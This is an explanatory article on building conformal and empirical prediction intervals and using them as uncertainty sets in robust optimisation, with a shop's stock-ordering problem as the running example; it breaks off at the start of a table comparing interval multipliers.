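# Conformal prediction intervals as uncertainty sets for forecast-driven decisions

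## Why a decision needs more than a point forecast

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an interval around a forecast. It uses the forecaster's past errors to set the width, so that the interval contains the outcome with a chosen probability. Robust optimisation is a way to make decisions when some of the relevant numbers are uncertain. The planner specifies the values those numbers might take and picks the decision whose worst result over those values is best. Together, the two methods let a planner act on a forecast that will be partly wrong. A shop can use them to order stock, a battery operator to choose when to charge, and a ride-hailing company to position its drivers.

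Most such decisions start from a point forecast, a single predicted value for an uncertain quantity. In *Choice under uncertainty*, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) observe that most firms work with point forecasts and warn that a single number creates "an illusion of certainty". Chatfield (1998) had already objected in *Prediction Intervals* that point forecasts "give no guidance as to their likely accuracy", and noted that most companies did not regularly produce anything better for internal use.

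The usual way to act on a point forecast is to insert it into the decision problem as if it were certain and then solve the problem, an approach called predict-then-optimise. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call this the standard paradigm and illustrate it with vehicle routing, where one model predicts the travel time on every road and a solver then uses the predictions to find near-optimal routes. This is practical because a firm can keep its forecasters and planners in separate teams and swap in a better forecasting model without changing the solver.

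A point forecast is sometimes enough. A driver who wants the shortest journey on average needs only the average time on each road, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The spread of the times doesn't affect which route is best. This works because the total is linear in the unknown quantities. Many costs are not, and stock ordering is about the simplest example.

### A shop ordering for tomorrow

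A shop must order tonight for tomorrow. Its forecast of demand is 100 units. Each unit left over at closing time costs the shop 1, and each unit that a customer wanted and could not buy costs it 3. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If the shop orders *a* units and demand turns out to be *D*, its cost is

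c(a, D) = 1 × max(a − D, 0) + 3 × max(D − a, 0).

Predict-then-optimise leads the shop to order 100 units, because that order costs nothing if demand is exactly 100. If demand is 90, the shop has ten units left over and pays 10. If demand is 110, it is ten units short and pays 30. Ordering 100 treats the two errors alike, although a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus of the same size. The shop should order more than 100, but it is harder to determine how much more.

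If the shop adds one unit to an order of *a*, the extra unit saves 3 when demand exceeds *a*; otherwise it stays on the shelf and costs 1. The extra unit is therefore worth buying, on average, as long as 3 × P(D > a) > P(D ≤ a), or equivalently P(D ≤ a) < 3/4. So the order with the lowest average cost is the 75% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below on three days out of four. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, give the general rule that the best order is the demand quantile at the "critical fractile", which is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the costs of a missing unit and an unsold unit.

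The shop can work out the fraction 3/4 from its costs alone. To turn that fraction into a number of units, the shop also needs to know how widely demand varies, which the forecast of 100 doesn't show. Two shops could both have a forecast of 100, with demand equally likely to fall anywhere from 90 to 110 at the steady shop and anywhere from 60 to 140 at the erratic one. Their average costs for three possible orders are as follows.

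| Order | Steady shop (90 to 110) | Erratic shop (60 to 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| 105 | 7.5 | 35.6 |
| 120 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

The steady shop should order 105 and the erratic one 120. The size of the adjustment matters as well as its direction, because a steady shop that ordered 120 would pay twice as much as if it had ordered the forecast amount.

Kolassa and colleagues give an example with more lopsided costs. A baker makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50 and gives the leftovers away, so each sale lost to a shortage costs $1.40 in margin and the critical fractile is about 93%. If demand is normally distributed around a forecast of 500 with a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618 bagels. If the standard deviation is 20, the baker should make about 530.

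One could reasonably object that the shop merely asked for the wrong point forecast. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that effective point forecasting requires specifying in advance either the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile, or the error measure used to evaluate the forecast. A forecaster who knew the shop's costs could forecast the 75% quantile directly, and the shop could order that amount. For one product with fixed costs, this is a good solution and possibly the best one. It becomes awkward when costs change from week to week, when several decisions use the same forecast, or when products compete for the same shelf. The quantile is also an estimate, so it can be wrong like any other forecast.

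### Intervals and their coverage

A prediction interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For its forecast of 100, the shop might give an interval from 80 to 125 with a stated probability of 90%. The bounds need not be equally far from the forecast. A prediction interval for one day's demand is different from a confidence interval, which concerns average demand. With 400 independent days of records and a standard deviation of 20 units, a 95% confidence interval for the shop's average demand extends about 2 units either way, while a 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's demand extends about 39 units either way if demand is normally distributed.

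Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Statisticians usually write the target as 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will accept, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

Conformal prediction in its basic form delivers marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as an average over the randomness in both the new case and the past cases that set the interval's width. This average can hide large differences in coverage between different kinds of cases. For example, an interval that contains demand on 96% of weekdays but only 75% of weekend days has marginal coverage of 90% over a seven-day week. A shop that does most of its trade at weekends would then have the less reliable intervals on its busiest days.

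The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones, such as cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack. Suppose tomorrow's forecast error is exchangeable with 19 past errors and no two are equal. Then tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, whatever distribution the errors follow. Demand at a shop with rising sales or a Christmas rush is plainly not exchangeable, but the forecast errors may be nearly so if the forecaster captures these patterns.

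### From an interval to a protected decision

An uncertainty set is the set of outcomes against which a planner protects a decision. For the shop it could be every demand from 80 to 125. Writing the set as *U*, robust optimisation means choosing the order that solves

minimise over *a* the largest value of c(a, D) for *D* in *U*.

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, contrast robust optimisation with stochastic optimisation, which minimises an average and therefore needs a known or estimated probability distribution. Robust optimisation needs only the set, and the planner accepts responsibility for the outcome only if it falls inside that set. The critical-fractile calculation above is an example of stochastic optimisation. The robust order will generally differ from it because it is chosen to guard against the worst demand in a range rather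 than to do well on average.

An uncertainty set that is too small leaves out demands that occur, while one that is too large makes the shop pay every day to protect itself against demands that almost never come. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the real outcome, gives the planner a principled way to choose the size, because a guarantee with the same probability applies to the decision. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) prove in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* that if a decision stays within some limit, such as a maximum cost, for every outcome in a conformal set, it will stay within that limit for the real outcome with at least the set's coverage probability.

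The full task, in order, runs like this:

1. Fit a forecaster to part of the historical record.
2. Measure its errors on data that it did not see during fitting.
3. Form a prediction interval from those errors.
4. Turn the interval into an uncertainty set. With one product and one day the interval already is the set; several products or several days require a choice of shape.
5. Solve for the decision with the best worst case.
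6. Check on later data how often outcomes fell inside the set, and what the decisions cost compared with simply trusting the forecast.

Zhao and colleagues call the core of this sequence Predict-Calibrate-Solve. It keeps the forecaster fixed, so it works with either a spreadsheet formula or a neural network.

A model's errors on the data used to build it are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Chatfield cites neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data, whose one-step errors typically had a standard deviation about twice as large on new data as on the data used to build them. An interval based on the smaller errors would have been far too narrow. A calibration set avoids this problem because it is kept out of model fitting and used only to measure forecast errors.

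Another problem is that shops record sales rather than demand. If the shop stocks 100 units and sells all 100, demand may have been 100 or 150, and the record looks the same. The record is therefore missing high demand, the side on which errors cost 3 instead of 1. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that when past stock never exceeded some level below the highest possible demand, more records of the same kind cannot remove the problem, but a few days of deliberately high stock can greatly reduce it. They studied orders based on the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for partly hidden observations, and measured regret, the expected cost above that of the best possible order. With 50 observations, replacing one with a high-stock day cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. The running example assumes that the shop can observe demand itself, perhaps because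 customers order online and the shop logs the requests it cannot fill.

Planners can choose from three main kinds of interval. A conformal interval's width is based on errors on the calibration set, with a small correction that guarantees the target marginal coverage if the data are exchangeable. An empirical interval is based on historical values or past errors, without that correction. A conservative interval is deliberately wide, with bounds based on physical limits, historical extremes or a worst-case inequality.

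### Where the approach came from

The idea of building prediction intervals from a forecaster's errors on unseen data is older than conformal prediction. Chatfield describes a 1971 proposal by Williams and Goodman, who fitted a method to the first part of a series, forecast the next part, and moved the dividing line forward one observation at a time. They tried it on monthly counts of business telephone lines and took their intervals from the percentiles of the resulting errors. The results were promising, but few people adopted the method. Chatfield presumed this was because it required too much computation for the time.

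Robust optimisation began at almost the same time. Gorissen and colleagues credit Soyster with its first published study, in 1973, but say that most of the field's development came in the fifteen years before their 2015 guide.

Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences. Vladimir Vovk had studied under Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to know what makes a finite sequence look random. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk developed the framework with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. The original version had to refit the model for every candidate outcome. In 2002, Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou introduced the split version, which fits the model only once and is now the most widely used. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing a book with Vovk.

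The explicit link between the two fields dates from 2021. Researchers had already built uncertainty sets with probability guarantees, but those guarantees depended on assumptions about the distribution or on large samples. In *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Johnstone and Cox (2021) pointed out that a statistician's prediction region and an optimiser's uncertainty set "become equivalent" when conformal prediction supplies the region, so the coverage guarantee holds for a sample of any size. In their simulations, the conformal sets came closer to the target coverage than sets based on a normal distribution, but did not lead to better worst-case costs.

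## Building a split conformal interval

Split conformal prediction covers the first three steps of the shop's task, from fitting a forecaster to forming an interval. For example, Zhao and colleagues apply it to deep-learning demand forecasts for an online grocer.

### The procedure

Suppose a planner has a record of past cases, each with some inputs *X* (the day of the week, the weather, the price) and an outcome *Y* (demand). The planner wants an interval that contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give essentially this recipe:

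1. Split the record into a training set and a calibration set of *n* cases.
2. Fit the forecaster *f* on the training set only.
3. For each calibration case, compute the absolute error |Y − f(X)|.
4. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error *q*.
5. For a new case, report the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

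The absolute error is one example of a conformity score, a number that measures how poorly a forecast matches its outcome. The method also works with other scores, and the choice of score determines the shape of the interval. The absolute error gives every new case the same margin *q*.

Say the shop has kept 19 days out of fitting and finds these absolute errors, in units of demand:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 23, 31.

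For 90% coverage, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 23. Tomorrow's forecast is 100, so the interval runs from 77 to 123.

### Why the interval has the right coverage

The forecaster is fixed after training, so the same formula turns every case into an error. If the *n* calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their *n* + 1 errors are therefore exchangeable too. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1, and the chance that its rank is *k* or lower is *k*/(*n* + 1).

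The new outcome falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than *q*, the *k*th smallest calibration error. In that event at most k − 1 calibration errors are smaller than the new one, so its rank is at most *k*. If the new error is larger than *q*, at least *k* calibration errors are smaller, and its rank is at least k + 1. Being inside the interval and having rank *k* or lower are therefore the same event, and

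coverage = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1).

Rounding up never makes a number smaller and adds less than 1 to it, so

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The shop's coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. The rank formula includes the "+ 1" because the new case is ranked with the calibration cases. With 19 errors this correction doesn't change the rank, but with 20 it raises the rank from 18 to 19. An empirical interval without the correction would then cover 18/21 of outcomes on average, or about 86%.

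Equal errors are common when demand comes in whole units. The lower bound on coverage still holds, because an outcome exactly on the edge of the interval counts as inside, but the upper bound does not. If a spare part has no orders on 97% of days and the forecast is always zero, *q* will almost certainly be zero given a large calibration set. The interval then contains only zero and covers 97% of days, although the target was 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new error ties with a calibration error.

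The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require that the calibration errors not be used to build the forecaster. A planner can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the shop tries two forecasters on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller errors. That forecaster may have done better partly by luck, in which case its calibration errors understate its errors on new days, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The shop should choose between the forecasters using only the training set.

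### The smallest usable calibration set

For *q* to be finite, the rank *k* must be at most *n*, the number of calibration errors. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1, so the shop needs at least 9 calibration errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, no recorded error is large enough, and Angelopoulos and colleagues set *q* to infinity. The resulting interval is valid, but a planner cannot optimise against it. With exactly the minimum number, *q* is the largest calibration error, so a single unusual day can set the margin for every later forecast.

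The minimum number of calibration errors roughly doubles if the planner wants separate protection on each side. The interval from 77 to 123 limits the total chance of a miss to 10%, but all the misses could be days of high demand, when each missing unit costs the shop 3. An exercise in the book by Angelopoulos and colleagues limits the chance of a miss to α/2 on each side by running the procedure once on the signed errors Y − f(X) and once on f(X) − Y, each at an error rate of α/2. For the shop, both ranks are ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so each bound uses the largest of the 19 errors. If the shop's worst under-forecast was 31 units and its worst over-forecast 20, the interval runs from 80 to 131. This is 5 units wider than before, but the probability that demand exceeds the upper bound is at most 5%.

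### Valid intervals can be wide, or wrong for some cases

A bad forecaster gets the same coverage guarantee as a good one, but its intervals are wider. In the steady shop, demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 90 to 110. With a forecast of 100 and a large calibration set, *q* is about 9 and the interval runs from 91 to 109. A broken forecaster that always predicts zero has errors between 90 and 110, so its *q* is about 108 and its interval runs from −108 to 108. Both intervals contain demand on about 90% of days, but only the first is useful for ordering stock. A planner comparing forecasters should therefore look at width as well as coverage.

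The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of case, such as weekdays and weekends. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that, when inputs vary continuously, correct coverage for every possible input cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. Weaker guarantees, such as correct coverage within a few large groups, are possible.

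### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. If many shops had the same forecaster and the same pattern of demand, but each calibrated on its own 19 days, their intervals would cover demand 90% of the time on average. A shop whose 19 days happened to be easy to forecast would get a *q* that is too small, and its intervals would miss too often until it recalibrated. A real planner has only one calibration set, so their coverage may be above or below 90%.

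If the errors are independent and have a continuous distribution, the variation in coverage from one calibration set to another can be calculated exactly. Let *F*(m) be the share of future errors no larger than a margin m, so the coverage a shop actually gets is *F*(q). Applying *F* to the calibration errors turns them into *n* independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and *F*(q) is the *k*th smallest of these. It therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1), matching the result of the rank argument. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

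For a target of 90% the formula gives the following.

| Calibration errors | Rank *k* | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 78.4% to 98.2% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

The average barely changes between the rows, but a larger calibration set reduces the chance of a bad draw. Halving the spread takes about four times as many errors in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs.

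That tail matters at the sample sizes many planners have. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) report that with 100 calibration errors and a 90% target, about 46% of calibration sets lead to coverage below 90%, and about 10% to coverage below 86%. For the shop with 19 errors, the Beta formula gives about a one-in-twelve chance of coverage below 80%.

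Discrete demand violates the assumption of continuous errors, so coverage bounds that don't require it are useful. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives two for independent data. The first, which Duchi credits to Vovk, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²), the coverage for a single calibration set of n errors is no lower than 1 − α − γ. Duchi's own bound is sharper because it accounts for rates near 0 or 1 fluctuating less than rates near one half. With 1,000 errors and 95% confidence, Vovk's bound guarantees coverage of 86.1% at a 90% target, and Duchi's guarantees 87.2%. At a 99% target, the guarantee rises from 95.1% to 97.7%. Duchi states these results for the plain quantile without the "+ 1" correction, and omitting that correction lowers the threshold by one rank in these examples.

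Duchi's bound also shows that coverage differs from its target by an amount of order √(α(1 − α)/n). Little improvement is possible, because even estimating a coverage rate from *n* independent cases gives an error of the same order.

All these results require independent errors, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. Suppose a hidden factor, such as roadworks outside the shop, inflates every error in some years and none in others, and each year's errors are otherwise independent. The errors within one year are exchangeable, but the shop learns only about that year's conditions by collecting more of them. A guarantee that averages across years can still hold, but results about how close one calibration set comes to the long-run error distribution no longer do.

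### Choosing the size and checking the result

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. A ride-hailing company can easily collect that many, but a shop with one product would need nearly three years of daily records on top of its training data, all from a period in which the forecast errors had a similar distribution.

A shop with fewer errors can use a higher rank. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use the Beta distribution to choose the lowest rank that keeps coverage above a stated minimum with a stated confidence. With 100 errors, a minimum of 90% and a confidence of 95%, the rank rises from 91 to 96. The average coverage becomes 96/101, about 95%, and the intervals are wider on most days. The same minimum and confidence require at least 29 errors, because even the largest of *n* errors gives coverage below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ,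 which first drops under 5% at n = 29. The shop with 19 errors can't get this assurance from any finite interval.

Sampling error also affects the last step, the check on later data. The observed share of outcomes inside the interval varies because the calibration set and the test period are both random samples. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the combined distribution, a Beta-binomial. With a 90% target, 100 calibration days and 100 independent test days, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 4.2 percentage points. A shop with that target therefore has strong reason to suspect an error in its code or a change in its customers if it observes 75%, but not if it observes 84%.

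Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the code more thoroughly by reshuffling the held-out cases many times into new calibration and test sets and averaging the coverage over the shuffles. This takes little computation because the forecaster stays fixed and the errors need computing only once. For data with a trend, it would check only the code, because shuffling hides the effect of time.

### Methods that use all the data

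Days held out for calibration cannot be used to train the forecaster. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note that a small training set can produce a poor model and wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes the margin erratic. Several methods avoid the split by fitting the model more than once.

Full conformal prediction, the original version, refits the forecaster for every candidate value of demand. To decide whether 110 belongs in tomorrow's set, the shop adds tomorrow to its record as if demand had been 110, refits the forecaster on all n + 1 days and computes all n + 1 errors. It keeps 110 if tomorrow's error is no larger than the error of rank *k* among the other *n*. It then repeats this for 111, 112 and every other candidate. When the candidate equals the true demand, the forecaster has been fitted to all n + 1 days in the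 same way, so the rank argument applies and coverage is at least 1 − α. This requires a fitting method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the data.

The procedure requires fitting the model once for each candidate demand value, which means 201 fits a night if demand could be any whole number from 0 to 200. Shortcuts exist for linear regression and a few related methods, but Barber and colleagues consider the procedure impractical for most other models. It can also produce several separate intervals instead of one, which is awkward for an optimiser that takes one lower and one upper bound.

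Full conformal prediction also has a theoretical weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a conformity score for which, with probability close to α, a planner draws a data set that gives zero coverage, so the predictions miss every time. Coverage averaged over data sets is still at least 1 − α. The score is highly artificial, and they do not expect ordinary scores to behave this way, but split conformal prediction with independent data rules the problem out for any score.

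The jackknife+ is a compromise between the two. For each past day *i*, the shop fits a model on all the other days, records the model's absolute error Rᵢ on day *i*, and uses it to make tomorrow's forecast mᵢ. This gives *n* low values mᵢ − Rᵢ and *n* high values mᵢ + Rᵢ. The interval's lower bound is the low value of rank ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, rounding down, and its upper bound is the high value of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

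The older plain jackknife uses the same leave-one-out errors as the jackknife+ but centres its interval on the forecast of one model fitted to all the data. The two intervals are nearly identical if leaving out one case hardly changes the model, but the plain jackknife can fail badly if the model is unstable. Barber and colleagues construct an example with zero coverage, using a fitting method that is always less accurate with *n* cases than with *n* − 1, so the leave-one-out errors are too small for the final model. The jackknife+ has guaranteed coverage of at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data, which is 80% when the target is 90%.

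The factor of 2 in the jackknife+ guarantee can't be removed in general, because Barber and colleagues construct distributions and fitting methods for which coverage comes arbitrarily close to 1 − 2α as the sample grows. These cases are pathological, and in their experiments coverage was usually close to 1 − α. They also prove coverage near 1 − α for stable models, but only with a lot of data. For a forecaster that averages the *K* most similar past days, their bound is 1 − α − 4√(K/n). With five neighbours and a 90% target, this improves on the general guarantee of 80% only when *n* is above 8,000.

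Fitting *n* models may still be too slow. CV+ divides the record into *K* groups and leaves out one group at a time, so it needs only *K* fits. Each fit uses slightly less data, which tends to make errors and intervals a little larger. With 1,000 cases, ten groups and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is about 78%, although *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that the method typically meets or exceeds the target in practice. Another variant, the jackknife-minmax, restores the full guarantee by combining the lowest and highest of the leave-one-out forecasts with the error of rank *k*, but Barber and colleagues find its intervals generally too wide.

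The table summarises their comparison for a 90% target.

| Method | Model fits | Guaranteed average coverage | Usual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | About 90% |
| Full conformal | One per candidate outcome and new case | 90% | About 90%, or more if the model overfits |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | None | About 90%, or less if the model is unstable |
| Jackknife+ | n | 80% | About 90% |
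| Jackknife-minmax | n | 90% | More than 90% |
| CV+ | K | Slightly under 80% | 90% or a little more |

Split conformal prediction is the better choice for a planner with plenty of data or a model that takes hours to train. The jackknife+ makes more sense for a shop with 60 days of records and a simple regression, where 60 fits take seconds and setting aside 30 days would hurt the forecast. Some models, such as ordinary linear regression, don't need refitting because their leave-one-out errors can be computed by reweighting the errors from a single fit. However, leaving out a day in the middle of the record means using later days to predict an earlier one, which is risky if demand drifts.

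The weaker guarantee matters most when someone has to certify the resulting decision. For example, a hospital that must show it will run out of a drug no more than one time in ten can't use the method's typical performance as proof. It could run the jackknife+ at a target of 95%, which guarantees 90% coverage, but the wider interval may cancel much of the benefit of using all the data.

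## Empirical and conservative intervals, and how their coverage differs

A planner can compute an interval without conformal prediction, often with a single spreadsheet formula. These older methods set the width differently, and some ignore the forecast.

### Four empirical recipes

Each of these gives the shop an interval with a 90% target:

- Quantiles of past outcomes: sort the recorded daily demands and report the range from their 5% quantile to their 95% quantile.
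- Quantiles of held-out errors: record the signed error Y − f(X) on days the forecaster did not see, find the 5% and 95% quantiles of these errors, and add each to tomorrow's forecast.
- Resampled errors: draw a past error at random, add it to the forecast, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the 5% and 95% quantiles of the results.
- A normal interval: compute the average *m* and standard deviation *s* of the held-out errors, and report the forecast plus *m*, give or take 1.645*s*.

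For a single day, resampling reproduces the quantiles of the errors with some simulation noise. It is more useful for totals such as a week's demand, where the shop can repeatedly add seven drawn errors to the week's forecast to get an interval, although this treats the daily errors as independent. Resampled intervals tend to cover too little in small samples. *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) corrects for this by resampling predictive errors, which are errors on points left out of the fit, instead of the smaller errors on fitted points.

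### How much the conformal correction matters

With 20 held-out absolute errors and a 90% target, the conformal correction raises the margin's rank from 18 to 19. A cautious shop might instead use the largest error, which has rank 20. By the rank argument, a margin of rank *k* gives coverage of *k*/21.

The same reasoning gives the coverage of the range from the lowest to the highest past demand. The *n* past demands divide the number line into *n* + 1 gaps, and if daily demands are exchangeable, tomorrow's demand is equally likely to fall into any of them. Only the two outer gaps lie outside the range, so its coverage is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

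| Interval (90% target where one applies) | 20 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile of absolute errors | 85.7% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Conformal quantile of absolute errors | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Largest absolute error | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Lowest to highest past demand | 90.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The ranks of the plain and conformal quantiles differ by at most one, so their coverage differs by at most 1/(n + 1) and the quantiles converge as n grows. With 1,000 errors, the difference in coverage is at most 0.1 percentage points, while random variation in the calibration set moves coverage by about 0.9 points in either direction. With 20 errors, the conformal correction adds 4.8 points of coverage and, if the errors are normally distributed, typically widens the interval by about 15%.

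With ample held-out data, the correction hardly matters. Including it does no harm, but a planner who sees a big difference between a "conformal" and an "empirical" interval built from thousands of errors should look for another cause, such as a different centre or a different set of errors.

The largest absolute error doesn't converge to a useful value as the shop collects more data. If errors are normally distributed, its median is about 2.1 standard deviations for 20 cases, 2.7 for 100 and 3.4 for 1,000, so the interval keeps getting wider.

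In a simulation from *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013), the missing correction accounts for slightly less than half of the shortfall in coverage. The simulation fitted a forecaster to 30 consecutive observations, recorded its error on the next one, and moved the window forward one step at a time, so a series of 120 observations yielded 90 errors. For an 80% target, the paper's formula picks the errors of rank 10 and 82, which would give coverage of 72/91, or 79.1%, if the errors were exchangeable. With a correctly chosen model and normal errors, actual coverage averaged 77.9%. Dependence between successive errors probably explains much of the remaining shortfall.

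Planners cannot always tell from a software label which interval they are getting. Nixtla's *Uncertainty quantification with Conformal Prediction*, a tutorial for a forecasting package, describes one option that takes quantiles directly from the errors. By default, the package measures errors on only two cross-validation windows. With just two errors for a given series and forecast horizon, even the larger one covers the next error only two times in three, whatever the nominal level.

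### The conformal step as a search for the shortest interval

The correction can also be understood as a safety margin in an optimisation problem. Suppose the forecaster is fixed and the interval must extend the same distance *t* either side of every forecast. The shortest such interval with enough coverage solves

minimise 2*t* subject to P(|Y − f(X)| ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

The shop doesn't know this probability, so it has to use the share of calibration errors no larger than *t* instead. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, point out that split conformal prediction solves this empirical problem with the slightly stricter requirement that the share be at least (1 − α)(n + 1)/n instead of 1 − α.

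With 20 errors and a 90% target, the margin must cover at least 94.5% of the errors, which means 19 of the 20. With 1,000 errors, the required share is 90.09%. With eight, it is 101.25%, which no finite margin can satisfy.

Le Bars and Humbert also bound the price of working from a sample. For independent data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the conformal interval is no longer than the ideal interval for a higher coverage level, namely

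1 − α + (1 − α)/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 errors, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, that level is 94.4%. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the interval is at most about 16% longer than the ideal one. With 100 errors, the formula gives a level above 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

"Shortest" here applies only to intervals of constant width centred on a given forecast. A different forecaster might allow a shorter interval. Le Bars and Humbert show that minimising squared error in training, the usual practice, is not generally the best way to find such a forecaster, and they propose minimising the 1 − α quantile of its absolute errors instead.

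### Centre and width are separate choices

People often compare a conformal interval around a forecast with an interval read off historical demand. These intervals differ in both their centre and the rule that sets their width. The two differences can be separated, because the conformal rank can also be applied to past demands without a forecast, and the plain quantile can be applied to forecast errors.

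An interval's centre can matter far more. Say a shop's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 units of 80 on weekdays and within 10 units of 150 at weekends. With plenty of data, the 5% and 95% quantiles of past demand are about 71 and 157. A forecast that uses the day of the week needs a margin of only 9 units on each side. Both intervals cover 90% of days, but the historical one is nearly five times as wide.

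When demand drifts, the historical interval can also lose coverage. Lee and Scholtes simulated a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. With an 80% target, intervals built from quantiles of past outcomes covered the next value only 57.9% of the time, while those built from quantiles of forecast errors covered it 77.5% of the time. The forecasting method was not the right one for this data, but its forecasts followed the series as it moved.

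Signed errors can also correct a biased centre. Lee and Scholtes ran another simulation in which they added a constant bias of one standard deviation to every forecast. Intervals from the usual formula, which assumes an unbiased model, covered 59.5% of outcomes one step ahead, compared with 78.2% for intervals from quantiles of signed errors. A conformal interval built from absolute errors would keep its coverage but would be wider because of the bias. If the shop's forecasts were always 10 units too low and demand otherwise varied normally around them with a standard deviation of 10, the 90% margin from absolute errors would be about 23 units. With signed errors, the shop could move the centre up by 10 and use a margin of about 16.

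Lee and Scholtes prove that the coverage of error quantiles approaches the target as the record grows, even when the forecasting model is wrong. Their proof assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. *Empirical prediction intervals for additive Holt–Winters methods under misspecification* (Yang, Tang and Yau, 2024) establishes a similar result for a class of procedures that includes Holt–Winters, a popular method for series with trends and seasons. Both are large-sample results, so unlike the conformal guarantee, they don't establish any level of coverage for a particular number of errors.

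### Widths based on a standard deviation

A normal interval needs less data than a quantile because it uses every error to estimate the spread. Its coverage depends on whether the errors are normal and how well the shop knows their standard deviation. With 20 independent normal errors, the multiplier of 1.645 gives average coverage of about 87.5%. A multiplier of 1.77, from Student's t distribution, raises this to 90% by allowing for uncertainty in the estimated average and spread.

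Skewed errors are a harder problem because more data doesn't solve it. When Lee and Scholtes drew errors from an exponential distribution, which has one long tail, normal intervals with an 80% target covered 86.7% of outcomes one step ahead in one model, while error quantiles covered 78.1%. Coverage above the target can hide too many misses on the costly side. For exponential errors with a known standard deviation, a 90% normal interval covers 92.9% of outcomes, and every miss is in the long tail. If that tail is high demand, the shop exceeds its upper bound on 7.1% of days instead of the 5% it planned for, and each missing unit on those days costs 3.

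Chebyshev's inequality requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. If the variance is finite, the probability of falling *k* or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Setting this bound to 0.1 gives k = √10, or about 3.16. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a quantity that equals its mean 90% of the time and otherwise lands √10 standard deviations above or below it, with equal chances, meets the bound exactly.

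Most forecast errors have a much less extreme distribution than that. If the planner assumes that the distribution has a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality gives a smaller multiplier.

| Target | Normal distribution | Any single-peaked distribution | Any distribution (Chebyshev) |
|---|---|---|---|
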